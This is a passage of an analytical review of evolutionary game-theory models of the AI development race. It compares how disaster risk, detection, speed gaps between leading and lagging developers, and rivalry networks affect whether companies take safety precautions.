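Fernández Domingos and Han study a race that lasts only nine rounds on average. It uses the same round payoffs, but the prize is only 100, or about 11 per round. In prize per round, it resembles a 900-round race in the base model, for which the threshold is about 0.7. They find that Conditionally Safe does best at a risk of 0.9 but not at 0.6, which also fits this threshold, though again only loosely.

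In other games, reciprocity is valuable because it protects cooperation that benefits both sides. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* explains this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Cooperation becomes possible if another round is likely enough, because players can then reward or punish each other for the last one. A new calculation from the payoffs above shows that a round of a very long AI race is a prisoner's dilemma only if the disaster risk is between 0.50 and 0.58. Below 0.50, two Unsafe developers earn more than two Safe ones, so reciprocity can uphold a norm of Safe development that reduces what both developers earn.

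### The dilemma in reverse

In a million-round race, selection favours Conditionally Safe over Always Unsafe when the disaster risk is above 0.25, but developers earn more all Safe than all Unsafe only when it is above 0.50. Between these values, the population can settle on Safe even though developers would earn more if all were Unsafe. At a risk of 0.4, for example, their average payoff per round is 1 when all are Safe and 1.2 when all are Unsafe. According to a new calculation from the published payoffs, with 100 developers, an imitation strength of 0.1 and all three strategies available, the population spends about six-sevenths of its time all Safe.

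Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should promote risk-taking, or "speedy innovation", in this zone because it would raise social welfare, by which they mean the developers' average payoff. Payoffs are worth measuring as well as how often developers behave well. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (2024) shows that rewards and punishments can raise cooperation while lowering welfare, because they cost money. But here too, the average payoff leaves out harm to the public.

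The gain from risk-taking here has little to do with innovation either. If the prize is negligible and nobody detects Unsafe play, all-Safe pays more when

p > 2c/b

and the speed gain does not appear at all. Developers earn more in an all-Unsafe population because they save the cost of safety. If safety slowed them down but cost nothing, all-Safe would pay more at any disaster risk above zero. At a risk of 0.4, each developer gains 0.2 per round from an all-Unsafe population and accepts a 40% chance of disaster. A public loss equivalent to just 0.5 per round from each disaster would cancel the gain.

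Adding developers makes this problem worse because they share one market but each bears the full cost of safety. With a market income of 6 per round, two developers earn more from all-Safe than from all-Unsafe when the disaster risk is above 0.33. With five developers, the risk must be above 0.83. The threshold for Conditionally Safe stays at 0.17 in both cases. By Han and colleagues' measure, regulators would therefore encourage Unsafe play over a wider range of risks when there are more developers.

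If an Unsafe developer's disaster also wipes out its rival's earnings, Safe play becomes less attractive in a long race, and the threshold for Always Safe rises from 0.64 to 0.74. Han and colleagues count this as an improvement in welfare because more developers take risks in the zone where risk-taking is beneficial. But their comparison of all-Safe and all-Unsafe populations leaves out the harm to careful developers, since neither population contains a Safe developer with an Unsafe rival.

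### Does Conditionally Safe escape the disaster risk?

The low threshold of 0.25 depends on a questionable entry in the payoff table. Conditionally Safe gets the full payoff of 2 per round against Always Unsafe, with no deduction for disaster, although it plays Unsafe in every round after the first. This conflicts with Han and colleagues' own general rule that the disaster risk rises with the share of Unsafe rounds.

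One possible defence is that only a winner can have a disaster. Cimpeanu and colleagues tie the risk to the safety steps that the winning team skipped, and Fernández Domingos and Han apply it only to developers that finish first or tie for first. Conditionally Safe finishes half a step behind Always Unsafe, so it would avoid the risk. But in a million-round race, a single Safe round would then protect a developer from the risk created by 666,666 Unsafe rounds.

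If Conditionally Safe does run the risk, its payoff against Always Unsafe falls to about 2 × (1 − p). Its threshold in a long race then rises from 0.25 to 0.50, which is also the disaster risk above which developers do better if they are all Safe. At a disaster risk of 0.4, the population would be all Unsafe about three-quarters of the time, up from about one-seventh. Reciprocity would still help, since the threshold for Always Safe is 0.64, but it would no longer keep the population Safe when developers would be better off Unsafe. Without detection, the case for promoting risk-taking in long races therefore depends on a developer being able to play Unsafe for almost the whole race without any danger to itself.

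### Detection

Detection hardly matters in a short race, but it matters much more in a long one, where nearly all of a developer's income comes from the market. A caught developer loses its market income for that round, and its Safe rival gets the whole market of 4. At a detection chance of 0.5, a Safe developer with an Unsafe rival averages 1.8 per round, three times what it earns without detection. The next table gives new calculations for very long races, using the supplement's formulas and the published payoffs for Conditionally Safe.

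| Detection chance | All-Safe pays developers more if p is above | Always Safe is risk-dominant if p is above | Conditionally Safe is risk-dominant if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 (any risk) | 0.17 |

Always Safe benefits most when detection is frequent. Conditionally Safe responds to an Unsafe rival by playing Unsafe, and outsiders may then catch it too. Always Safe keeps playing Safe and collects the market income whenever its rival is caught.

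Detection also produces a reversed dilemma that doesn't depend on sparing Conditionally Safe from disasters. Once the detection chance exceeds about 18%, Always Safe becomes risk-dominant at disaster risks where developers would still earn more if all were Unsafe. For example, with a 50% detection chance and a 20% disaster risk, selection favours Safe even though developers earn 1 per round if all are Safe and 1.2 if all are Unsafe.

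Han and colleagues recommend less monitoring in such cases. With no monitoring, the all-Unsafe developers in this example would earn 1.6. More monitoring would also end the conflict, since at a detection chance of 0.75 they would earn only 0.7 and be better off playing Safe. But they would then earn 1 instead of 1.6. This is why Han and colleagues find that heavy monitoring lowers welfare when the disaster risk is low. When the risk is high, they find that an intermediate level is best. All these results count income that developers lose through detection as a loss to society, even if customers were right to refuse an unsafe product.

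A lasting penalty has a much stronger effect. Han and colleagues find that if a caught developer loses its market income for a substantial part of the remaining race, the outcome in a long race is the same as with certain detection. Unsafe play then earns almost nothing, however low the disaster risk. This holds for any detection chance above zero, because over so many rounds outsiders will almost certainly catch an Unsafe developer early.

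### Does the size of the speed gain still matter?

Han and colleagues write that speed does not influence the zones in the late regime. Their own formulas support this only in part. Without detection, Always Safe is risk-dominant in a very long race if

p > (4c(s + 1) + 2b(s − 1)) / (b(1 + 3s))

which depends on the speed gain s. (Cimpeanu and colleagues restate this condition and the one for all-Safe with the inequality signs reversed. Read literally, their versions would favour safety when disasters are unlikely, but their description of the boundaries agrees with the original.)

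| Speed gain (s) | Always Safe, short race | Always Safe, long race | Conditionally Safe, long race | All-Safe pays more, long race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Increasing the speed gain from 1.2 to 3 raises the threshold for Always Safe by 0.23 in a long race and by 0.17 in a short one. At a speed gain of 3, an Unsafe developer takes three-quarters of the market from a Safe rival, whose remaining share just covers the cost of its precautions. The effect of speed is gradual because a developer that is 1% faster gets only a slightly larger share of the market, not the entire prize.

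Speed doesn't affect the threshold for Conditionally Safe because this strategy matches an Unsafe rival after one round. Real developers might need much longer to notice that a competitor has stopped taking precautions. If Conditionally Safe took a quarter of the race to react, its threshold would be 0.35 at a speed gain of 1.5 and 0.41 at a speed gain of 3. These figures come from a new calculation that keeps the published exemption from disasters. The longer a developer can hide that it is cutting corners, the more it gains from the extra speed, even when the prize is negligible.

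## What if some developers are faster whatever they choose?

A developer with a large enough speed advantage has little reason to cut corners, because it wins the race anyway. But a small advantage makes safe development harder to sustain than it is among equals. Both results come from a new extension of the base model, since no published evolutionary model of the AI race appears to include developers with fixed, unequal speeds. Han and colleagues first describe participants who differ in speed, but then assume that a higher speed "may only be achievable by cutting corners".

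In the extension, every race is between a leader and a laggard. The laggard advances one step per round when it plays Safe and s steps when it plays Unsafe. The leader moves r times as fast with either choice. Everything else matches the 100-round race from the base model, with a speed gain of 1.5, a prize of 10,000 and no detection. For now, each developer is either Always Safe or Always Unsafe.

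### Two populations instead of one

The base model has a single population in which any developer can copy any other. If speeds are fixed, two separate populations, leaders and laggards, are a more sensible starting point. Developers would then copy only others in their own population, because a slow company that copied a fast one would be judging a choice by results it could not get itself.

Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, use the same approach for four populations: developers, regulators, users and media commentators. Developers copy developers, regulators copy regulators, and so on. Their populations differ in role, and their developers all face the same payoffs, but the equations carry over. If x is the share of leaders that play Safe and y is the share of laggards that do, then

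rate of change of x = x(1 − x) × (leader's payoff from Safe − leader's payoff from Unsafe)

rate of change of y = y(1 − y) × (laggard's payoff from Safe − laggard's payoff from Unsafe)

The leader's payoffs depend on y and the laggard's on x, so each population responds to the other.

Balabanova and colleagues also give a simple test for states in which each population is uniform, such as all leaders Safe and all laggards Unsafe. Such a state is stable if, in every population, the current action earns more than the alternative. Finding these stable states therefore requires only each side's best reply, the action that earns it more against what the other side is doing. *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (2026), which applies such equations to a game with two roles, adds that every stable resting point is a Nash equilibrium, a combination from which neither side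 gains by switching alone.

### A laggard that cannot catch up

If the leader is twice as fast (r = 2), a Safe leader finishes in 50 rounds and an Unsafe laggard in 67. The leader therefore takes the prize whatever the two choose, and the laggard earns only its share of the market.

| Leader plays | Laggard plays | Leader earns per round | Laggard earns per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 201.7 | 0.33 |
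| Safe | Unsafe | 201.3 | 1.71 × (1 − p) |
| Unsafe | Safe | 303 × (1 − p) | 0 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 302.7 × (1 − p) | 1.33 × (1 − p) |

These payoffs give four best replies:

- Facing a Safe laggard, the leader prefers Safe if 201.7 > 303 × (1 − p), which means a disaster risk above 0.33.
- Facing an Unsafe laggard, the leader compares 201.3 with 302.7 × (1 − p), and the threshold is again 0.33.
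- Facing a Safe leader, the laggard prefers Safe if 0.33 > 1.71 × (1 − p), which means a disaster risk above 0.81.
- Facing an Unsafe leader, the laggard earns nothing by playing Safe, so it prefers Unsafe unless disaster is certain.

Leaders and laggards both play Unsafe when the disaster risk is below 0.33, and both play Safe when it is above 0.81. In between, leaders play Safe and laggards play Unsafe.

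The leader's threshold is 1 − 1/s, the lower end of the base model's dilemma zone. Competition keeps equally fast developers Unsafe up to about 0.78, but a leader that can't lose the race only weighs collecting the prize sooner against the chance of losing it, much as a monopolist would.

The laggard, by contrast, skips safety for a small gain: it saves 1 per round in costs and gets a slightly larger share of the market. Measures that have little effect in a short race between equals therefore work well on it. If a regulator paid for its precautions, the disaster risk above which the laggard prefers Safe would fall from 0.81 to 0.22. A 50% chance of detection would lower that threshold to 0.61.

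Falling further behind makes the laggard less careful. Its threshold for preferring Safe rises from 0.72 when the leader is 1.6 times as fast to 0.90 when the leader is 2.5 times as fast. At a speed gap of 3, a Safe laggard gets a quarter of the market, which only just covers the cost of its precautions, so it never prefers Safe. This barely changes developers' average payoff, because the laggard earns so little. It might matter much more to the public, since a small company's unsafe product can hurt as many people as a large company's.

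These thresholds assume that a developer can lose the race and still have a disaster. Cimpeanu and colleagues instead assume that only the winner can have one, so a laggard that can't win runs no risk and plays Unsafe at any value of p. The better rule depends on the danger. Faulty medical software can ruin a laggard long before anyone wins the race, but only the leader risks a disaster that requires the most advanced system.

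### A laggard that can catch up by cutting corners

If the leader is only 1.2 times as fast, it still wins when both make the same choice. But a Safe leader loses to an Unsafe laggard, because it needs 83 rounds to finish and the laggard needs 67.

| Leader plays | Laggard plays | Leader earns per round | Laggard earns per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 121.2 | 0.82 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0.78 | 152.2 × (1 − p) |
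| Unsafe | Safe | 182.6 × (1 − p) | 0.43 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 182.2 × (1 − p) | 1.82 × (1 − p) |

The best replies now depend heavily on what the other side does:

- Facing a Safe leader, the laggard prefers Unsafe unless the disaster risk is above 0.99, because cutting corners wins it the whole prize.
- Facing an Unsafe leader, the laggard can't win, and it prefers Safe above a risk of 0.76.
- Facing a Safe laggard, the leader prefers Safe above a risk of 0.34.
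- Facing an Unsafe laggard, the leader must also play Unsafe to win, and it does so unless the risk is above 0.99.

When the disaster risk is below 0.76, laggards play Unsafe whatever leaders do, and leaders have to play Unsafe too. Between 0.76 and 0.99, no combination of strategies is stable. If both groups are Safe, laggards switch to Unsafe to win the prize, and leaders then switch to Unsafe to win it back. Laggards can no longer win the prize, so they return to Safe to protect their income. Leaders can then return to Safe as well, and the cycle starts again.

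Most of the cycle is unsafe. At a disaster risk of 0.8, the replicator equations imply that, averaged over a cycle, 0.2% of leaders and 30% of laggards play Safe. At 0.9, the figures are 1.7% and 14%. Laggards go back to cutting corners as soon as a few leaders play Safe, because Safe leaders are so easy to beat.

Chance doesn't make developers safer in finite populations. With 100 leaders, 100 laggards and an imitation strength of 0.1, everyone plays Unsafe 96% of the time at a disaster risk of 0.8 and 91% of the time at 0.9. The populations stay in that state for a long time because a laggard facing Unsafe leaders gains little from returning to Safe, less than 0.07 per round at a risk of 0.8. Imitation therefore barely favours the switch, and it takes many attempts to spread. The other three steps of the cycle succeed almost every time a newcomer tries them.

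#### Why a small gap is worse than none

If the two populations had equal speeds, a state in which everyone plays Safe would be stable above a disaster risk of 0.67. With a speed gap of 1.2, the risk must exceed 0.99, because a slower developer has almost nothing to lose by not playing Safe. When speeds are equal, a Safe developer expects half the prize and earns 51 per round. A slightly slower developer that plays Safe loses every race and earns 0.82.

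Even a 1% gap has this effect, which suggests the model exaggerates it. In a real race, a developer that is 1% slower might still win through luck or a better idea. Suppose a Safe laggard had a one-in-four chance of beating a Safe leader, while an Unsafe laggard always beat a Safe leader. The laggard would then prefer Safe when the disaster risk exceeded 0.83, so a small gap would still have an effect, but a much weaker one.

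Research on other games also finds that inequality harms cooperation. *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas* combines evolutionary game theory with simulations. It reports that cooperation declines as power becomes more unequal in both the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, where two people benefit from a job that either could do. The AI race differs once the gap between developers exceeds the speed gain, because the slower developer can no longer compete for the prize.

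The result also depends on what happens to the prize after a disaster. If a surviving rival inherits it and the disaster risk is above about 0.60, a leader does best to stay Safe even against an Unsafe laggard, because it collects the prize whenever the laggard has a disaster. The cycle therefore disappears above that risk, but laggards keep playing Unsafe until the risk reaches 0.99.

#### A leader that can answer back

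If two developers are equally fast, one that plays Conditionally Safe falls half a step behind an Unsafe rival in the first round and never catches up. A faster leader can catch up. With a speed gap of 1.2, the leader covers 1.2 steps in the first round and an Unsafe laggard covers 1.5. The leader then switches to Unsafe and moves at 1.8 steps per round, so it draws level in the second round and goes on to win the race.

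This means the laggard no longer wins the prize by playing Unsafe. It earns 0.82 per round by playing Safe and about 1.82 × (1 − p) by playing Unsafe, so it prefers Safe once the disaster risk p exceeds 0.55, rather than 0.99. If the laggard plays Unsafe from the start, the leader still wins as long as it responds within about 33 rounds, half the time the laggard needs to finish.

However, this protection works only if nearly every leader is ready to respond to unsafe play. As long as laggards play safely, Conditionally Safe leaders earn exactly as much as Always Safe ones, so Always Safe can spread among leaders by chance. At a disaster risk of 0.8, laggards again gain from playing Unsafe once 1.5% of leaders are Always Safe.

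### What if laggards copy leaders?

Companies imitate more successful rivals, and a laggard may not know whether a leader owes its success to its methods or its computing power. Suppose leaders and laggards still race each other, but any developer can copy any other. A laggard that copies a leader adopts the leader's safety policy but stays slow.

McAvoy and Hauert (2015), in *Asymmetric Evolutionary Games*, studied this kind of copying in general, where players can imitate each other's strategies but not their underlying types. They prove that in large networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours and payoffs only weakly affect copying, the population behaves approximately as if all players were alike and had the average payoffs. Hauert, Saade and McAvoy (2018), in *Asymmetric Evolutionary Games with Environmental Feedback*, report a similar equivalence for players whose locations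 differ in quality but do not change.

The same averaging applies to leaders and laggards. When imitation is weak, developers copy one another almost at random, so Safe play becomes about equally common in both groups. The outcome then depends on the average payoffs of Safe and Unsafe across the two groups.

With a speed gap of 2, a Safe developer facing a Safe rival averages 101, halfway between the leader's 201.7 and the laggard's 0.33. An Unsafe developer facing a Safe rival averages 152.4 × (1 − p), where p is the disaster risk. Safe therefore earns more than Unsafe when p is above 0.34, and the threshold is the same against an Unsafe rival.

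| | Speed gap of 2 | Speed gap of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers copy only their own kind | All-Safe is stable if p is above 0.81 | All-Safe is stable if p is above 0.99 |
| Anyone copies anyone, weak imitation | All-Safe is stable if p is above 0.34 | All-Safe is stable if p is above 0.64 |

Laggards now play Safe because leaders do, even when this lowers their own payoff. At a disaster risk of 0.6 and a speed gap of 2, a laggard earns 0.69 per round by playing Unsafe and 0.33 by playing Safe. It sees Safe leaders earning over 200 and concludes that Safe is the better choice. Laggards make the same mistake in the other direction below a risk of 0.34, where they copy leaders who play Unsafe.

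With a speed gap of 1.2, an all-Safe population can remain stable above a risk of 0.64, but this doesn't ensure that a population will become all-Safe. Safe becomes risk-dominant only at a risk of 0.76, close to the 0.78 for equal developers, so copying across the two groups removes most of the harm that the small gap caused.

Averaging becomes unreliable when imitation is strong. In McAvoy and Hauert's simulations of a snowdrift game with 500 players, half with low costs and half with high ones, averaging works at an imitation strength of 0.01 and clearly fails at 0.5. Payoffs in the AI race are far larger, so averaging fails at weaker imitation. Suppose there are twice as many laggards as leaders, the speed gap is 1.2, the disaster risk is 0.8 and nearly everyone is Safe. Averaging predicts that Unsafe newcomers die out, but in a new calculation with an imitation strength of 0.1, they spread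 among the laggards. Safe leaders earn the most, but laggards more often compare themselves with other laggards, among whom the Unsafe ones do far better.

McAvoy and Hauert contrast imitation with reproduction, in which offspring inherit both strategy and type. One business equivalent is a leader buying a failing rival and giving it the leader's chips and staff, so that the rival gets the leader's speed as well as its safety policy. This process would gradually remove the speed gap, which imitation alone can't do.

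### What happens when developers look ahead?

Several models of leaders and laggards assume that players anticipate each other's choices rather than copy one another. These models provide a separate check on the extension, although they also differ from it in other ways.

#### Does a larger lead make the leader more careful?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model this case in *Racing to the Precipice*, the technical report behind their 2016 article. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team receives 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival.

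When all capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the leader's safety level is 0.6 and its lead over the second team is 0.3. To overtake, the second team must cut its own safety to just under 0.3, so it would win with about a 30% chance of success. If enmity is 0.5, letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) to the second team, which is also 0.3. So 0.6 is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake.

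A wider spread of capabilities therefore makes disaster less likely. With two teams, maximum enmity and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the formula gives a 67% chance of disaster. If the range is 0 to 5, the chance falls to 19%.

In the extension, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a large gap protects the leader's safety. When the gap is small, their model has a stable outcome, while the extension leads to either universal Unsafe play or a cycle. The leader in their model can lower its safety level just enough to discourage the second team, but developers in the extension can choose only Safe or Unsafe. The second team in their model also does no damage, because only the winner builds an AI, whereas in the extension it stays in the market with an unsafe product.

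What teams know about capabilities also affects the risk. In the example with capabilities between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 67% if every team knows all of them. Developers in the extension don't need to know their rivals' speed, but copying within separate populations has much the same effect, because leaders and laggards each learn what works for their own group.

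#### When does a laggard take risks?

In the extension, a laggard gambles on the prize if it can catch up by cutting corners. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary manuscript, reaches a similar conclusion about rival states. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge about a technology and is equally likely to move up a level in each period. It can deploy the technology now or wait. Deploying at the limit of its knowledge gives it a better chance of winning but is more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both sides. At the third level, the technology is safe and certain to work.

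Stafford and colleagues compare a tie at the second level with a race in which one state is still at the first. Under suitable conditions, whether the laggard makes the race more or less dangerous by catching up depends on enmity multiplied by the effectiveness of its current technology. If the product is low, nobody takes any risk. In a middle range, the laggard waits, and catching up increases the danger. If the product is high, the laggard deploys immediately, and catching up reduces the danger because it can then get the same performance more safely. They compare the laggard to a runner, who gives up when far behind but is tempted to take a shortcut when slightly too far behind to win honestly.

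The extension supports the point about catching up. At a disaster risk of 0.8, closing a speed gap of 1.2 would let an all-Safe population become stable. Laggards that are far behind stop taking risks in Stafford and colleagues' model, but in the extension they keep cutting corners, and the further behind they are, the higher the disaster risk at which they do so. This is because waiting is free in Stafford and colleagues' model, while a laggard in the extension pays for safety in every round and earns income from the market. Without that expense and income, a laggard with no chance of the prize would earn nothing whether or not it cut corners, so it would be indifferent.

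In their model, a disaster normally hurts both sides, unlike in the extension. They found the same patterns in a version where it hurts only the state that caused it, so this difference probably matters less than the income.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the extension's result for a large gap. In its model, two countries, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose once whether to pause the development of superintelligence or race. If a country that races wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that hurts both. In one of the four possible outcomes, called Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

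In their formulas, the outcome depends on the gap between the two countries. The thresholds below are for the case in which the winner gets everything and uncertainty about the technology is low, with the harm from a catastrophe measured in multiples of the value of a safe win. If the countries are level, both race when the harm is below 1.6. Above that, both could pause, but up to 8.9 they could also get stuck in a race. If the frontrunner would instead win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, both race below 1.4 and both pause above 3.6. In between, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

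When its chance of winning rises to 99.3%, the frontrunner pauses however small the cost, but the laggard keeps racing until the cost reaches 4.1. Racing increases the laggard's chance of winning from 0.7% to 2.9%. Since only the winner can cause a catastrophe, the laggard's racing adds less than half a percentage point to the risk. The laggard in the extension also keeps racing, but it does so for the income because it has no chance of winning.

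Roussel and colleagues find no cycle when the gap is small, because a racing rival gives each country more reason to race. A country in their model always has some chance of winning, and it gets no income for staying safe. In the extension, a laggard facing an Unsafe leader can no longer win and would be risking its income for little, so it may return to Safe.

#### Would a leader let a laggard catch up?

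The two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* have the same top speed, though one may be ahead because it moved faster earlier. Safety research advances at its own steady pace. If the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits.

In one equilibrium, both firms always race. In another, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the firm that is behind races and the leader eventually pauses until its rival or safety research catches up. Once the firms are level, both slow down if they are not too far beyond the limits of safety. If safety research has fallen too far behind, the leader keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting.

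Which equilibria are possible depends on the disaster rate. Suppose a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 with its own capability and shrink at a rate of 1 with its rival's, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. Permanent pacing from a level start is then impossible if the effective disaster rate is below 0.5. Both equilibria exist between 0.5 and 1, and only the pacing one of the two exists above 1.

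In the middle range, the leader's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a disaster rate of 0.9 and a small lead. If the rival will race forever, the leader earns 0.3396 in the paper's units by slowing down until the rival catches up and 0.3448 by racing immediately, so it races. If the leader can count on the rival to slow down as well, it gives up the lead.

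A careful leader and a racing laggard also appear in the extension when the speed gap is 2, but the leader loses nothing by being careful. With a gap of 1.2, the leader is worse off being careful unless it can respond later. Fudenberg and Koh's leader can be careful because the disaster would ruin both firms, so the laggard also wants to slow down once it catches up. In the extension, a laggard that overtakes by cutting corners risks only its own earnings.

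In both models, safety depends on noticing what a rival is doing. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before a firm's internal progress becomes visible. At moderate disaster rates, pacing may then be possible only if the delay is short enough, because a firm racing in secret can otherwise build too large a lead. A Conditionally Safe leader in the extension faces a similar limit, with 33 rounds to react.

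| Model | What the gap measures | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension, speed gap of 2 | Speed | Safe above a disaster risk of 0.33 | Unsafe up to 0.81 |
| Extension, speed gap of 1.2 | Speed | Unsafe, or nearly always Unsafe in a cycle, up to 0.99 | Unsafe up to 0.76, then part of a cycle |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Capability | Safer the larger its lead | Loses, and its safety level has no effect |
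| Stafford and colleagues | Knowledge | Waits, or deploys to pre-empt the laggard | Gambles if its technology is good enough and enmity is high |
| Roussel and colleagues | Overall capability | Pauses if far enough ahead | Races unless a catastrophe would be very costly |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Past progress | May pause until the laggard catches up | Races |

### A lead in months is a position, not a speed

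People often describe one AI developer as some number of months behind another. This lag describes position and doesn't show which developer is faster. If two developers move at the same speed and one starts three months late, it stays three months behind. If they start together and one is 1.2 times as fast, the slower one takes 14.4 months to get where the faster one was after 12, and 28.8 months to get where it was after 24, so the lag grows from 2.4 months to 4.8. Detecting a difference in speed therefore requires measuring the lag at least twice to see whether it changes.

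In the models by Stafford and colleagues and by Fudenberg and Koh, one side can be ahead of the other, but both can progress equally fast. Roussel and colleagues combine computing power, research progress and national income into one number, which doesn't separate how far a country has come from how fast it can progress.

A lead in position has a different effect from a lead in speed. Suppose two equally fast developers both play Safe, and the one behind has D steps left. If it switches to Unsafe at a speed gain of 1.5, it needs D/1.5 rounds to finish. The leader needs D minus its lead. The laggard can therefore overtake only if

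lead < D/3

A laggard with 100 steps to go can overcome a 20-step lead, but one with fewer than 60 cannot. The leader becomes harder to catch as the finish approaches, even though neither developer is faster than the other. A laggard that could calculate this would cut corners early or, if it cared only about the prize, not at all. Real laggards don't know where the finish is, and neither do the participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, who turn to Unsafe play when they fall behind.

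## Does it matter who competes with whom and who copies whom?

Most of the models so far let any developer race any other, but real companies compete in some markets and stay out of others. Cimpeanu and colleagues put the developers of the base model on networks and found that Safe play can spread at lower disaster risks if a few developers have far more rivals than the rest.

Developers in these simulations have different numbers of links to rivals, but they all choose between the same two speeds, so the results don't show differences between fast and slow developers. The results also depend on developers comparing their total earnings from all their races. If they compare average earnings per race instead, nearly all of the effect of unequal links disappears.

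### The networks

Linked developers race and can copy each other. The simulations arrange the links in four main ways:

- In the *complete graph*, all 100 developers are linked to one another, as in the base model.
- In the *square lattice*, 1,024 developers sit on a 32-by-32 grid and each is linked to its four nearest neighbours. The grid wraps around, so nobody is on an edge.
- In the *Barabási–Albert network*, developers join one at a time and each newcomer links to two existing developers, preferring those that already have many links.
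- In the *Dorogovtsev–Mendes–Samukhin network*, each newcomer picks an existing link at random and connects to the developers at both ends. This creates many triangles, so a developer's rivals are often each other's rivals too, a property called clustering.

The last two are scale-free networks, in which most developers have few links and a handful, called hubs, have very many. Each network has 1,000 developers with four links on average. By the standard formula for the Barabási–Albert type, about half of the developers have only two links, and the largest hub has around 80.

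Every developer plays either Always Safe or Always Unsafe. Initial strategies are assigned at random, so about half begin as Always Safe. The imitation strength is 1, and each result for a type of scale-free network averages 250 runs.

### Less Unsafe play in short races, sometimes more in long ones

The lattice gives almost the same results as the complete graph. In short races, the only visible difference is a little Safe play just below the upper threshold of the dilemma zone, where the complete graph has none. Linking each developer to eight neighbours instead of four changes very little.

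Scale-free networks make a large difference. In short races, they reduce Unsafe play over much of the dilemma zone. Clustering reduces it further, most clearly at disaster risks of 0.5 and 0.65. The networks don't help near the bottom of the zone, where Cimpeanu and colleagues still recommend regulation.

In long races, scale-free networks have a mixed effect. They increase Unsafe play where developers earn more from it, which Cimpeanu and colleagues count as an improvement, but sometimes also where developers would earn more if all were Safe.

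These results are averages over many runs, whereas a real industry gets only one. An average of 40% Unsafe could mean that 40% of developers play Unsafe in each run, or that 40% of runs end with everyone playing Unsafe. The second is possible because networks with very unequal links tend to drive a population towards a single strategy, according to Pinheiro and Hartmann (2017) in *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes*.

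### How a hub spreads its strategy

A new calculation from the published payoffs shows how hubs can help Safe play in a short race. With a disaster risk and a detection chance of 0.5 each, a Safe developer earns 51 per round against a Safe rival and 1.8 against an Unsafe one. An Unsafe developer earns 75.6 per round against a Safe rival and 38.3 against an Unsafe one. The table lists the totals over all of a developer's races.

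| Total earnings per round | Half of its rivals are Safe | All of its rivals have copied it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe hub with 40 links | 1,056 | 2,040 |
| Unsafe hub with 40 links | 2,277 | 1,530 |
| Unsafe developer with 4 links | 228 | 153 |

A hub earns more because it takes part in more races. An Unsafe developer with four links could earn at most 302, even if all its rivals were Safe, so it is almost certain to copy the Safe hub when the two are compared. Small developers would copy an Unsafe hub for the same reason, since a hub's higher payoff comes from having more links.

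A Safe hub earns more from each race as its rivals turn Safe, and its total nearly doubles. An Unsafe hub loses the Safe rivals it was beating, and its total falls by a third. If the two hubs are linked and one then compares totals, the Unsafe hub will switch to Safe.

The order matters, because at the start the Unsafe hub earns more than twice as much as the Safe one. Fortunately for safety, hubs rarely compare themselves with each other. A developer with four links looks at a given rival in one comparison out of four, but a hub with 40 links does so in one out of 40, so most followers have copied their hub before the hubs meet. The Safe hub pulls ahead once enough of each hub's rivals have done so:

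| Disaster risk | Share of each hub's rivals that must have copied it |
|---|---|
| 0.35 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 85% |
| 0.65 | 68% |
| 0.75 | 53% |

This fits what Cimpeanu and colleagues found. Hubs, which they define as developers with at least a third as many links as the best-connected one, lean towards Safe in the dilemma zone, most clearly at disaster risks of 0.65 and 0.78. They also found that networks don't help when the risk is low. Clustering probably makes it easier to reach the required share, because a hub's followers then compete with one another and are less exposed to developers that follow someone else.

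Once all the followers have copied their hubs, a Safe hub earns 51 per race and an Unsafe hub of equal size earns 76.5 × (1 − p). These are also the payoffs in all-Safe and all-Unsafe populations, and the lower end of the dilemma zone is where they are equal. In effect, hubs whose rivals copy them push the population towards the strategy with the highest payoff for developers as a group, which is Unsafe below the dilemma zone.

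#### Why hubs can get it wrong in a long race

In their long-race tests, Cimpeanu and colleagues use a detection chance of 0.6. At a disaster risk of 0.3, a Safe developer earns 1 per round against a Safe rival and 2.04 against an Unsafe one. An Unsafe developer earns 0.67 against a Safe rival and 0.90 against an Unsafe one. Safe play earns more against either kind of rival, so on a complete graph, where every developer competes with every other, it would spread from any starting share.

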